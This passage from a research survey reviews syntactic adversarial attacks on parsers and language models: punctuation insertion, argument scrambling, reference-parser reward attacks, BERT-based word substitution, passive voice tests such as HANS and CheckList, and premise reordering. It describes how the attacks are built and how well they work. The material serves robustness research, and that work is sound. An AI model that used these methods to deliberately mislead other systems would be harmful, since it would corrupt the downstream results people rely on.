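Extra marks hurt the Stanford parser and MaltParser most, probably because both are *projective*, meaning they can only build trees whose links don't cross. For example, inserting a dot after the first word of the committee sentence gives "The . committee rejected the proposal on Monday". The dot should attach to the root, "rejected", but that link crosses the one between "The" and "committee". If a projective parser links the dot to the root, as it was trained to, it has to attach "The" to the wrong word. One such error can lead to others, because these two parsers build the tree step by step. At the highest insertion rate they lost about 18 points, while the other three parsers lost between 9 and 13. Deleting marks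 can't create crossing links, and under deletion the two projective parsers did only slightly worse than the rest.

Søgaard and colleagues also conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation than older ones, but that depends on how one measures sensitivity. Without punctuation, UUParser's errors rose from 8.2% of words to 13.1%, an increase of 60%, while MaltParser's rose by only 37%. But MaltParser lost more accuracy in absolute terms (5.3 percentage points against 4.9). UUParser's relative increase is larger mainly because it made fewer errors to begin with.

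The result in the table's last row is almost guaranteed, since a parser that ignores dots and commas can't react to them. Training without punctuation is one of several possible defences, but it lowered the score by 2 points on normal text, so the marks do carry useful information. At the lowest injection rate, the ordinary UUParser still scored slightly higher. On four sets of informal web text, the version trained without punctuation scored between 0.6 points lower and 2.2 points higher than the ordinary one.

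### Moving the tree along with the words

A program can also rearrange a hand-parsed sentence and keep its dependency links. This is easiest in languages that mark grammatical roles on the words themselves. In the Hindi sentence "Ram ne Gopal ko kitab di" ("Ram gave Gopal a book"), "ne" marks the giver and "ko" the receiver, so reordering the phrases doesn't change who gave what to whom.

In *Leveraging Newswire Treebanks for Parsing Conversational Data with Argument Scrambling*, Bhat, Bhat and Sharma (2019) trained a parser on Hindi news, where 92% of transitive sentences have the order subject, object, verb. It scored 92.08% LAS on other news text. The score fell to 64.30% on 506 sentences from film scripts and Twitter, each with at least one phrase out of its usual place. The parser often failed to find the direct object when it wasn't next to the verb.

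That drop of 28 points mixes the effect of word order with the effect of moving from news to film dialogue. To help separate the two, Bhat and colleagues took 4,000 of the news sentences, generated about 9,000 reordered versions with their trees, and added them to the training data. These versions introduced new word orders but no new vocabulary or subject matter. The score on film dialogue rose to 73.94%, while the score on news fell by a third of a point. Unfamiliar word order therefore probably accounts for at least a third of the original drop.

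Studies of other languages also found that word order affects parsing. Gulordava and Merlo (2016), in *Multi-lingual Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, rearranged treebanks in twelve languages and found that parsing became less accurate as dependency links grew longer and word order more variable. *The Galactic Dependencies Treebanks* (2017) reports that accuracy fell slightly even when the new word orders were already common in the language.

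None of this gives an estimate for English. English uses word order to distinguish subject from object, so far fewer phrases can move without changing the meaning. Those that can, such as "on Monday", often appear at the front of sentences in ordinary text, so English news used to train a parser contains many examples of this order.

### Letting other parsers stand in for the truth

Han and colleagues wanted to rewrite whole sentences freely, so they couldn't work out the correct tree in advance. They used three parsers instead: the one under attack, A, and two reference parsers, B and C, with different designs. If B and C agree on a tree and A produces another one, A is probably wrong. They built this into a score for each rewritten sentence x′:

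s_p(x′) = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

Here f compares the trees that two parsers give for x′. Han and colleagues say that f measures difference, but the signs in the score only make sense if f is higher when the trees agree. The score is then highest when B and C agree with each other and A agrees with neither.

A network similar to SCPN learned to rewrite sentences by trial and error, with this total reward:

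s = s_p − 0.001 × perplexity + 100 × BERTScore

Perplexity measures how improbable the new sentence is under GPT-2, so subtracting it favours fluent text. BERTScore compares the meanings of the two sentences using a neural network's representations of their words. Once trained, the attack network rewrites a sentence in one pass, without querying the parser.

Parser A was the *deep biaffine* parser, a widely used neural design from 2017. It disagreed with B and C about the head of 4.6% of words in the original Penn Treebank test sentences and 24.1% in the rewritten ones. The share of sentences with at least one disagreement rose from 40.7% to 89.0%. A simpler attack, which replaced single words using gradients, caused disagreements on 11.5% of words and 67.4% of sentences. These figures exclude sentences on which B and C disagreed with each other.

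Parsers B and C can agree on a wrong parse, so Han and colleagues asked trained volunteers to check 50 rewritten sentences by hand. The volunteers found that A had assigned the wrong head to 18.3% of words and made at least one error in 72% of sentences. The attack therefore worked, but less well than the automatic figures suggested. Part of the gap is expected, because an attack that searches for sentences where A disagrees with B and C will also find some where B and C make the same mistake. The volunteers could also see B's and C's parses while checking, which may have biased their judgments towards those parses.

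The choice of references matters a great deal. When Han and colleagues replaced B and C with two more copies of A's design, trained from different random starting points, the volunteers found only 11.4% of words wrong. With two copies of B's design, they found 13.6% wrong.

This attack also changes words and meaning. A version aimed at a part-of-speech tagger turned "Market crumbled" into "The market went". The rise from 4.6% to 24.1% therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from changes in grammar.

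### Keeping the grammar and changing the words

The correct parse of a sentence depends on its grammar, so an attacker can also change the meaning while preserving the grammar, which is the reverse of a syntactic alteration. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) accept replacing "black" with "white", or "dog" with "cat", because the parse tree stays the same.

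The black-box attack replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol to see which words the parser relies on most. For each of those words, the language model BERT generates substitutes that fit the context, and the attack discards any with a different part of speech. It then chooses the substitute that lowers the parser's score most. In a sentence about "the link between the futures and stock markets", changing "stock" to "exchange" made the deep biaffine parser give four words the wrong head.

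An attack that replaced up to 15% of the words lowered the parser's unlabelled score from 95.52% to 88.69% and caused new errors in 51% of sentences. With white-box access, the attack lowered the score to 80.35% and succeeded on 77% of sentences. It replaced between two and three words per sentence on average.

Changing one phrase can also cause parsing errors in another. Zheng and colleagues changed up to three words in one phrase and looked for new errors inside a separate, non-overlapping phrase. The white-box attack succeeded on 40% of the sentences that had two suitable phrases, and on 29% when at least one word separated them. In restructured sentences, an unusual opening phrase might similarly cause parsing errors much later in the sentence.

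Replacing prepositions caused the largest drop, 15.6 points in the white-box attack, compared with 4.5 for adjectives. Some of the parses counted as errors may be correct. If "on Monday" becomes "of Monday" in the committee sentence, the phrase should attach to "proposal" instead of "rejected". Zheng and colleagues excluded prepositions from their main attack, but three evaluators still judged that only 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box ones kept their original structure.

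*A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2021) presents *DepAttacker*, which aims to produce better examples than an earlier method. That method could make faulty changes, such as turning "Most of those freed had spent at least 25 years in prison" into "Most of those freed were spent at least 25 years in prison". DepAttacker takes its substitutes from four sources and applies four filters. Evaluators judged that 85% of its examples kept the original structure, but it succeeded on only 44% of sentences, compared with 51% for the earlier black-box attack.

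Adding the filters one at a time shows how much they matter:

| Filters in use | Sentences attacked successfully | Unlabelled score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89% | 72.21% |
| + word similarity | 75% | 79.87% |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 81.52% |
| + perplexity | 44% | 88.95% |

Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with synonym attacks on classifiers. Here too, half the apparent successes disappeared when the edits had to be good English.

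Much of the remaining weakness seems to concern vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues excluded substitutes absent from the parser's training data, the attack's success rate on a standard version of the parser fell from 55.3% to 45.5%. The errors also depend on the model. Adversarial examples found against this version worked on 45% of sentences when tested on the same design trained from a different random seed, but on only 25% to 28% when the parser used other word representations. A new attack still lowered the LAS of a parser that used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, from 95.41% to 89.42%.

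### Semantic parsers

A *semantic parser* produces a representation of meaning instead of a tree. It turns a question such as "what state is the largest in population" into a formula that a database can evaluate. An edit that preserves the question's meaning doesn't change the correct formula, so the usual definition of an adversarial example applies again.

*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested three neural semantic parsers on questions about US geography, flights and job listings. One of its six edits used SOW-REAP, the reordering system from 2020, to reorder each question. A reordered question might read "the largest population is in what state". Three crowdworkers compared each reordering with the original, and the researchers kept it only if at least two said the meaning was the same. They kept 61% of the reorderings, compared with 82% of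 back-translations.

Reordering lowered accuracy (in %) far more than most edits do to classifiers:

| Parser | Geography | Flights | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 90.07 → 29.78 | 72.28 → 40.66 | 89.53 → 39.53 |
| Coarse2Fine | 90.78 → 48.93 | 87.04 → 52.10 | 84.88 → 48.83 |
| TranX | 93.61 → 41.13 | 79.51 → 47.89 | 90.69 → 67.44 |

These are average-case drops, so worst-case accuracy could be lower still. Inserting a random function word, by contrast, usually cost only a few points.

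The table may overstate the effect of word order. One example that passed the crowdworkers' check, "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi", is garbled as well as reordered. The score also requires the output to match the reference formula exactly, so an equivalent formula written differently counts as wrong. The parsers also had little training data. The geography set has 600 training questions, and a parser trained on so few may have learned to expect certain words in certain positions. Still, the drops are so large and consistent that garbled questions are unlikely to explain all of them.

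### What a wrong parse does to a system built on it

A wrong parse tree does harm only if something uses it, as rule-based rewriting programs do. The risk grows when a program applies several edits in a row, because it then has to parse sentences it has already restructured.

How much one program's errors affect the next depends on what other input the next program receives. In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) measured this effect between a part-of-speech tagger and a parser that uses its labels. They added typing errors to 14 treebanks in different languages. When every content word had an error, a graph-based parser that received only the words fell from 79.35% to 70.59% LAS. A version that also received part-of-speech labels fell from 77.44% to 59.23%. With labels computed from the clean text, that version scored 72.45%, so errors in the labels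 accounted for about 13 points of its loss.

By analogy, a system that relies on parse trees should degrade faster than one that reads only the words, though this isn't a general rule, even in their experiments. A simpler type of parser, which assigns each word a code describing its links, did better with language-specific labels than without them at every level of noise. Typing errors also damage the words themselves, unlike changes of grammar.

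One recent result, however, suggests that parsers can handle mild grammatical edits. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* describes a way to feed parse trees into the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. On the edited fill-in-the-blank questions, the model with trees lost 1.3 points and changed 1.7% of its answers, compared with 3.7 points and 9% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the parser had often failed on these questions, the trees should have made the model less stable, so the parses were probably good enough.

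Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux (2026) note in *When Can You Prune Your Network?* that dependency parsing has fewer applications in language processing than it used to, though linguists still need accurate parses for their research. Most current language models process text directly, without a parser, so parsing errors can't affect them.

### Do language models parse restructured sentences better?

A language model can also parse a sentence if a user asks it to write out the tree. On ordinary text, specialised parsers are often still more accurate. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) gave two open models three example parses and asked them to parse 2,077 English sentences from the web. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4% LAS with the examples and 64.7% without them, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 73.2% with them and 62.9% without.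 Stanza, a specialised parser, scored 88.0%.

Neither model is among the strongest of 2026. Results also vary widely by language. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model with well-chosen examples scored 87.5% on Arabic, close to the 89.3% of a specialised parser. *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for African languages, reports 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52.5% for GPT-5.2, each with five examples. Without examples, GPT-5.2 scored only 16.5%, and the main difficulty was choosing the right labels. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) reports better parses when the prompt tells the model to give the parts of speech first, then the heads and then the labels.

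No one appears to have published a test of these models as parsers on passives, reordered sentences or altered punctuation, so it isn't known whether they share the older parsers' weakness. Language models were trained on far more varied text than the Penn Treebank, including plenty with missing or careless punctuation, which should help. But Afridi and colleagues found that examples with a similar sequence of parts of speech helped more than examples on a similar topic, by 1.9 and 2.7 points, and there would be fewer good examples for a sentence with an unusual structure.

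*Language Complexity Measurement as a Noisy Zero-Shot Proxy for Evaluating LLM Performance* (2025) reports that Gemini models often left punctuation marks out of their parse trees, despite an explicit instruction to include them. If the output identifies each head by its position in the sentence, one skipped comma could shift the numbering of every later word. Afridi and colleagues avoided this by numbering the words in the prompt, and they left punctuation out of the score.

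The missing experiment would be fairly simple, because a rule can generate the new parse tree after a time phrase is moved or a sentence is made passive. A researcher could edit the English test set that Afridi and colleagues used, have people check a sample of the new trees, and compare Stanza with the language models on the same sentences.

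## How much does switching between active and passive voice change a model's answers?

Few studies measure the passive on its own. Those that do mostly find that it changes accuracy by a few percentage points, sometimes upward. Most robustness tests, including the 2026 tests of large language models covered in a later section, combine the passive with other rewrites, so their totals don't show how much of the drop comes from voice. Even the separate results can be misleading, because a model that ignores grammar can give the same answer to both versions of a sentence.

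### When a passive keeps the meaning

Making a sentence passive changes its grammar but keeps its *thematic roles*, or who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther was punched by the tiger". In both, the tiger is the *agent* (the one punching) and the panther is the *patient* (the one punched). "The panther punched the tiger" has the same grammar as the first sentence but reverses the roles.

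The short passive, which has no by-phrase, omits who performed the action, and this can change the correct label in an inference test. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) contrasts "The analysts revised the forecast" with "The forecast was revised". "The analysts revised something" follows from the first sentence but not from the second. If a program drops the by-phrase from the premise, the correct label changes from "follows" to "neither", and a test that keeps the old label would count a model's correct answer as an error.

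A full passive keeps the agent but shifts emphasis from the agent to the event. This doesn't change whether the sentence is true, so it shouldn't change a model's inferences or factual answers, though it might reasonably change a judgment about tone or blame.

Sentences with two quantifiers, such as "everyone" and "at least two", are an exception, as in the earlier example of members reading reports. The linguist Noam Chomsky's classic pair is "Everyone in the room knows at least two languages" and "At least two languages are known by everyone in the room". If K(x, y) means that person x knows language y, the most natural readings are:

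- Active: for every x there are at least two y such that K(x, y).
- Passive: there are at least two y such that, for every x, K(x, y).

Suppose one person in the room knows only English and French and another knows only Hindi and Tamil. The active sentence is true, but the passive is false on its natural reading, because the two people share no language. The passive reading implies the active one, but not vice versa.

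Switching voice affects which reading people prefer, without ruling out the other. According to a linguistics lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, "Two languages are spoken by everyone in this room" has a very clear reading in which everyone shares the same two languages, but it can also mean that everyone is bilingual. Active sentences can be ambiguous too. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (2017) gives the example "Some man danced with every woman", which may involve one man or a different man for each woman. A voice test should therefore leave out sentences with two quantifiers, or have people check the labels.

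### Accuracy on passive inference pairs

Two studies of natural language inference report accuracy on passives separately. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. They made only the hypotheses passive, so "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, made both sentences passive in pairs from MNLI, a similar collection with more varied text. Their program uses a hand-written grammar to turn each sentence into a representation of its meaning, edits that representation, and generates a new sentence from it. It could do this for only 236 of about 10,000 evaluation pairs.

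| Model | Data | Passive items | Original accuracy | Passive accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 2,325 | 84.6% | 83.0% | −1.6 |
| ESIM (an LSTM) | SNLI | 2,325 | 87.9% | 80.8% | −7.1 |
| Fine-tuned transformer of 2018 | SNLI | 2,325 | 89.8% | 84.3% | −5.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 236 | 95.3% | 91.0% | −4.3 |

The SNLI drops are approximate because the original accuracies cover all 9,824 test items, and the items that can be made passive may be easier or harder than the rest. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so its 1.6-point drop can only come from the selection of items, the added words and the new verb form. If those lowered the other two models' accuracy by about as much, the new word order accounts for about 5.5 points of ESIM's drop and about 4 points of the transformer's.

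RoBERTa-large's two scores cover the same small set of pairs. The model changed its answer on about 14 of them and got about 10 fewer right overall, so a rough 95% interval for the drop is 1 to 7 points. Some of the new errors may also come from flaws in the test. Three experts checked 100 of the program's transformed pairs, and for edits meant to preserve the label, they agreed with that label 92% of the time. Li and colleagues also note that the grammar allows unnatural sentences, especially passives. For comparison, the model lost 6.7 points on about 1,000 pairs of *it-clefts*, sentences such as "It is Alice who is driving a car".

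### HANS and the lexical-overlap shortcut

A model can get faithful passives right without using any grammar by answering "follows" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) call this the *lexical overlap heuristic* in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, and built a test set called HANS to expose it and two related shortcuts.

The training data encourage the shortcut. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fit the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate rule for these negations and keep the shortcut for everything else.

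HANS has 1,000 examples of each sentence pattern, and two of its patterns pair a passive premise with an active hypothesis. The hypothesis follows from the premise in one pattern but not in the other, where it swaps who acted and who was acted on. The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on both patterns. One of the models, SPINN, combines words into phrases according to a constituency parse.

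| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." "The tourists supported the authors." | follows | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." "The senators helped the managers." | does not follow | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BERT would have looked perfectly robust to a change of voice if an attack had used only faithful passives. The second row shows that it gave the same answer regardless of who helped whom. Its average over the two rows is 50%, no better than guessing, since HANS merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer. BERT also scored 0% when both sentences were active and the hypothesis swapped subject and object, so the passive itself wasn't the main problem. Its accuracy on MNLI's own test set was still 84%.

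The pairs are manageable for people. On HANS as a whole, three linguists averaged 97% and crowdworkers averaged 76%. The crowdworkers were almost equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they weren't relying on the shortcut.

Kim and colleagues found the same weakness with 722 passive sentences that reversed the roles, such as "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Decomposable Attention classified 1.1% of them correctly, ESIM 1.4% and the transformer 5.4%. Many of these sentences are absurd enough to reject without reading the premise. A model trained on data that included such examples got 96% of them right from the hypotheses alone. The three models evidently had not learned to use this clue from the standard training data, but two of them improved greatly with extra passive examples, a defence covered in a later section.

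A small drop on passives that preserve the original meaning is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Li and colleagues didn't test passives with reversed roles, so RoBERTa-large could have kept 94% of its answers unchanged partly by matching words. A test needs both kinds of passive to distinguish a model that handles the change of voice correctly from one that ignores grammar.

### Duplicate questions, reading comprehension and translation

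On a different task, models made the opposite error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method of testing models with many simple examples made from templates. One of the tasks was to decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91% on the ordinary test data.

"Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are duplicates, but BERT got 65.8% of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa 98.6%. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are different questions, but BERT got 97.4% of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa 100%. In these two tests, RoBERTa almost always labeled questions as duplicates when the names came in the same order and as different when the order was reversed. Name order can't fully explain its answers, though, because it also always labeled pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?"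 and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates.

For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a large BERT model trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Given "Richard bothers Elizabeth" and the question "Who is bothered?", the model answered "Richard". It failed 60.8% of these tests, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. With three people, as in "Jose hates Lisa. Kevin is hated by Lisa. Who hates Kevin?", it failed 95.7%. The texts were short and artificial, and there is no matching score for purely active versions, so these results don't show how much switching voice lowers accuracy.

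Evidence from machine translation is harder to find. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) surveys methods that edit a sentence and compare the translations before and after, and none of them switches the voice. One likely reason is that several assume similar sentences should have similarly structured translations. A correct translation of a passive sentence can differ in structure from that of the active version, so a voice test would have to compare the meanings of the two translations.

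### Passive instructions

All these tests change the text that the model has to judge. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, changed only the instruction, for example from "Do you find this movie review positive?" to "Is this movie review found positive?" They tested LLaMA 30b and two sizes each of OPT and OPT-IML, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions. The six datasets covered sentiment, question answering and inference, with 500 examples for each prompt.

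| Dataset | Task | Mean change with passive prompts (points) | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment | +0.3 | −3.7 to +4.1 |
| IMDB | sentiment | +0.2 | −3.5 to +3.8 |
| BoolQ | yes-no questions | +1.5 | −0.6 to +6.3 |
| ARC-Easy | science questions | −2.5 | −4.3 to −1.0 |
| RTE | inference | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
| CB | inference | −1.0 | −3.0 to +0.7 |

Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the passive prompts lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points. They did worse in 18 cases, better in 11 and the same in one, and the typical change in either direction was 1.6 points. With passive prompts, LLaMA gained 6.3 points on BoolQ and lost 2.8 on ARC-Easy. Leidinger and colleagues had expected active prompts to work better, since they are shorter and more common, but concluded that they generally did not. Only the smaller OPT-IML consistently did at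 least as well with active prompts as with passive ones.

Voice also mattered less than some smaller edits. Replacing "must" with "might" in the prompts lowered the larger OPT model's accuracy on SST by 17 points. That edit slightly changes the meaning of the instruction, but not the task. The passive here also changes the meaning slightly, because it drops the "you" that is supposed to do the judging.

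These models date from 2022 and 2023, and some scored close to chance on the harder datasets. On ARC-Easy, for example, the smaller OPT scored 29% with active prompts, while guessing would score 25%. The results suggest that a passive instruction usually has only a small effect, but they don't show how current models would respond.

### Tracking agent and patient inside the model

Denning and colleagues examined internal representations, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to work out who did what to whom or worked it out and didn't use it. They used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the agent. For each one, they compared the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", with the role-swapped "The author saved the lawyer".

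In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the representation of the original sentence was closer to that of the role-swapped sentence than to that of the faithful passive. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be more similar. A similarity filter that made the models' error could reject a good passive and accept a reversed sentence, although these four are general language models, not encoders trained to measure similarity.

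The roles might still be present in some small part of the representation. The researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical patterns, and trained a linear classifier to decide from the representations whether two sentences assigned the same roles, including in patterns absent from its training. With only simple actives and passives, the classifier could have recognized sentences with the same meaning by checking whether the nouns had changed places and exactly one sentence contained "by". Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was much higher using some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, and reached 79% with the best one.

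Earlier studies found that models handled changes of voice better. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models gave highly correlated plausibility scores to the active and passive versions of a sentence, and that a classifier trained on both voices separated plausible from implausible events as well as one trained on a single voice. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) found that pretrained models distinguished the thing given from its recipient in both active and passive sentences.

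Different materials probably explain much of the disagreement. When one assignment of roles is far more plausible than the other, world knowledge helps a model identify the agent. Denning and colleagues removed that cue. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests that some confusion about roles may remain when events are merely unlikely. The models in the 2025 study were trained only to predict words and lacked the later training that chat models receive, so the results don't show how well a current assistant would answer a direct question about who did what.

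### Political statements in 2026

For recent models, the clearest measurement of voice on its own concerns opinions, which have no correct answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance with Causal Tracing*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. A language model switched the voice of 194 of the 239 statements, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Each model rated each version 30 times.

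They separated the variation in the ratings into three parts: differences between statements, differences between wordings of the same statement, and random differences between repeated answers. If a part has variance V, the typical difference it produces between two ratings is √(2V). For the voice changes, this gives the following figures in scale points:

| Model | Change of voice | Repeated answers | Different statements |
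|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.11 | 0.32 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

Switching voice changed the ratings more than random variation did, but the effect was smaller in the larger model of each family. The largest model tested has only 14 billion parameters, so this trend may not hold for much bigger ones. It-clefts had a larger effect than the passive in all four models.

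Most of these shifts were too small to turn agreement into disagreement. In three of the four models, the passive caused so few clear reversals that Huang, Padó and Weeber left it out of their analysis of where in the network reversals arise. Gemma-3-4B was the exception, and it also had the largest shift.

Some of the change in answers may come from awkward English. One statement began as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry" and became "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events upon entry". Emphasis in a policy statement could also matter to a human reader. Without human ratings of both versions, it is unclear how much of a one-point shift is a mistake.

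## How much does reordering the words change a model's answers?

Moving a phrase within a sentence has usually lowered accuracy on classification tasks by only a few points, though few studies measure this edit separately. Reordering the sentences of maths problems lowered the accuracy of four large language models by 7 to 16 points. Other results on "reordering" seem to contradict these, mainly because researchers use the word for three different edits.

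### Three kinds of reordering

*Grammatical reordering* moves a phrase to another grammatical position without changing the meaning. A *meaning-changing swap* also produces a grammatical sentence, but with a different meaning, as when "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog". *Scrambling* puts the words in an order that doesn't form a sentence.

| Edit | "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" becomes | Correct response |
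|---|---|---|
| Grammatical reordering | "On Monday the committee rejected the proposal" | the same answer |
| Meaning-changing swap | "The proposal rejected the committee on Monday" | a different answer, if the question is who rejected what |
| Scrambling | "Monday rejected the on committee proposal the" | none that people agree on |

Only reordering that keeps a sentence grammatical counts as an attack here. Besides fronting a time phrase, English allows the *dative alternation*, which turns "The chair sent the committee a report" into "The chair sent a report to the committee". A writer can also move a whole clause, but this can change what a pronoun seems to refer to. In "The committee rejected the proposal because it was late", "it" probably refers to the proposal, but in "Because it was late, the committee rejected the proposal", "it" could easily refer to the hour.

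The word "only" is a borderline case. "The committee only rejected the proposal" can mean that the committee rejected nothing else, or that it did nothing more than reject the proposal. "The committee rejected only the proposal" has just the first meaning, so moving "only" after the verb preserves the meaning for some readers and changes it for others. Moving it to the front ("Only the committee rejected the proposal") changes the meaning for everyone.

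People can also disagree when no such word is involved. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) asked five raters whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means the same thing when the centuries are swapped. Three said no and two said yes. The two centuries differ from each other in either order, but the question may still seem to ask for an explanation of the one named first.

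### Moving phrases in English and in freer languages

There is little evidence on English, because most studies combine such reordering with other edits. The two word-order edits that Dhole and colleagues tested lowered scores by 2 points or less on average. Scores fell far more for the semantic parsers described earlier, but scarce training data and garbled questions may explain part of that drop.

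*Case-marking* languages such as Hindi, which mark who did what on the words themselves, let an attacker reorder a sentence in more ways. *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* (2021) lists Russian, Hungarian, Latin, Tamil and Turkish among those with highly flexible order. In Russian, all six orders of subject, verb and object are acceptable, according to *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (2021). If a time phrase can also stand anywhere among them, a single clause has up to 24 versions.

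These versions aren't fully interchangeable. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) notes that word order in Finnish and Turkish mainly signals a sentence's topic or emphasis. A reordered Turkish sentence should therefore be true in the same circumstances as the original, but may be an odd reply to some questions.

Some grammatical word orders are rare. In *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a Turkish benchmark, only 3.07% of clauses with an explicit subject and object put the subject after the object or the verb. A model trained on similar text would see few examples of these orders. A similar gap in training data probably contributed to the Hindi parser's failures described earlier.

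*On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* found that translation systems handled free-order languages about as well as fixed-order ones, but only when the training set was large. It tested them on artificial variants of English in which tags mark the subject and object. For example, "follows the little cat#S the friendly dog#O" means that the cat follows the dog.

A model may be sensitive to reordering in Turkish even though Turkish word order is flexible. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) compares how much irregular word order raises a model's *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The increases for free-order and fixed-order languages largely overlapped. How a language's words divide into the pieces that a model processes seemed to matter more than whether its word order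 was free or fixed.

Surprisal does not measure accuracy, though. A direct test would ask a model the same questions in several natural word orders of Hindi, Turkish or Czech, but results of this kind are hard to find. Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) provide some of the material for Turkish in *TurBLiMP*, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 16 grammatical phenomena. They paid particular attention to flexible word order when designing it.

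### The order of premises

Researchers have studied the order of whole sentences more closely. Reordering sentences does not change the grammar within each one, so it is related to syntactic attacks but is not one itself. Its advantage is that the correct answer follows from logic. If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true, whatever order the three statements come in.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, generated problems with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz" and "Alice is fum". The model had to prove a conclusion, and an answer counted only if every step of the proof was valid. The researchers varied the order of the rules and measured how close each order was to the order in which the proof uses them:

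τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of rules that appear in the same order as in the proof, and D is the number that appear in the opposite order. Three rules make three pairs, so swapping two neighbouring rules in the proof's order gives τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The proof's order has τ = 1, and its reverse has τ = −1.

For proofs that need 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules added, the share of correct proofs over 200 problems was:

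| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved away from the proof's, while GPT-4-turbo did better with the exact reverse than with a mild shuffle. Many of the errors were invented facts. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to use the rules in the order given, and when the next rule didn't yet apply, they sometimes made up a fact that let them use it. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order.

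These drops are measured from the most helpful order possible, in which the rules appear in the order the proof uses them. People are unlikely to list rules that way before they have found the proof, so the figures reflect the benefit of a good order as much as the harm of a bad one.

The second experiment of Chen and colleagues started from ordinary text. They took 220 school maths problems of at least five sentences from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, and rewrote each with its sentences in another order, keeping the final sentence in place and checking by hand that the answer was the same. Their published percentages also reveal how many problems changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

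| Model | Original | Reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
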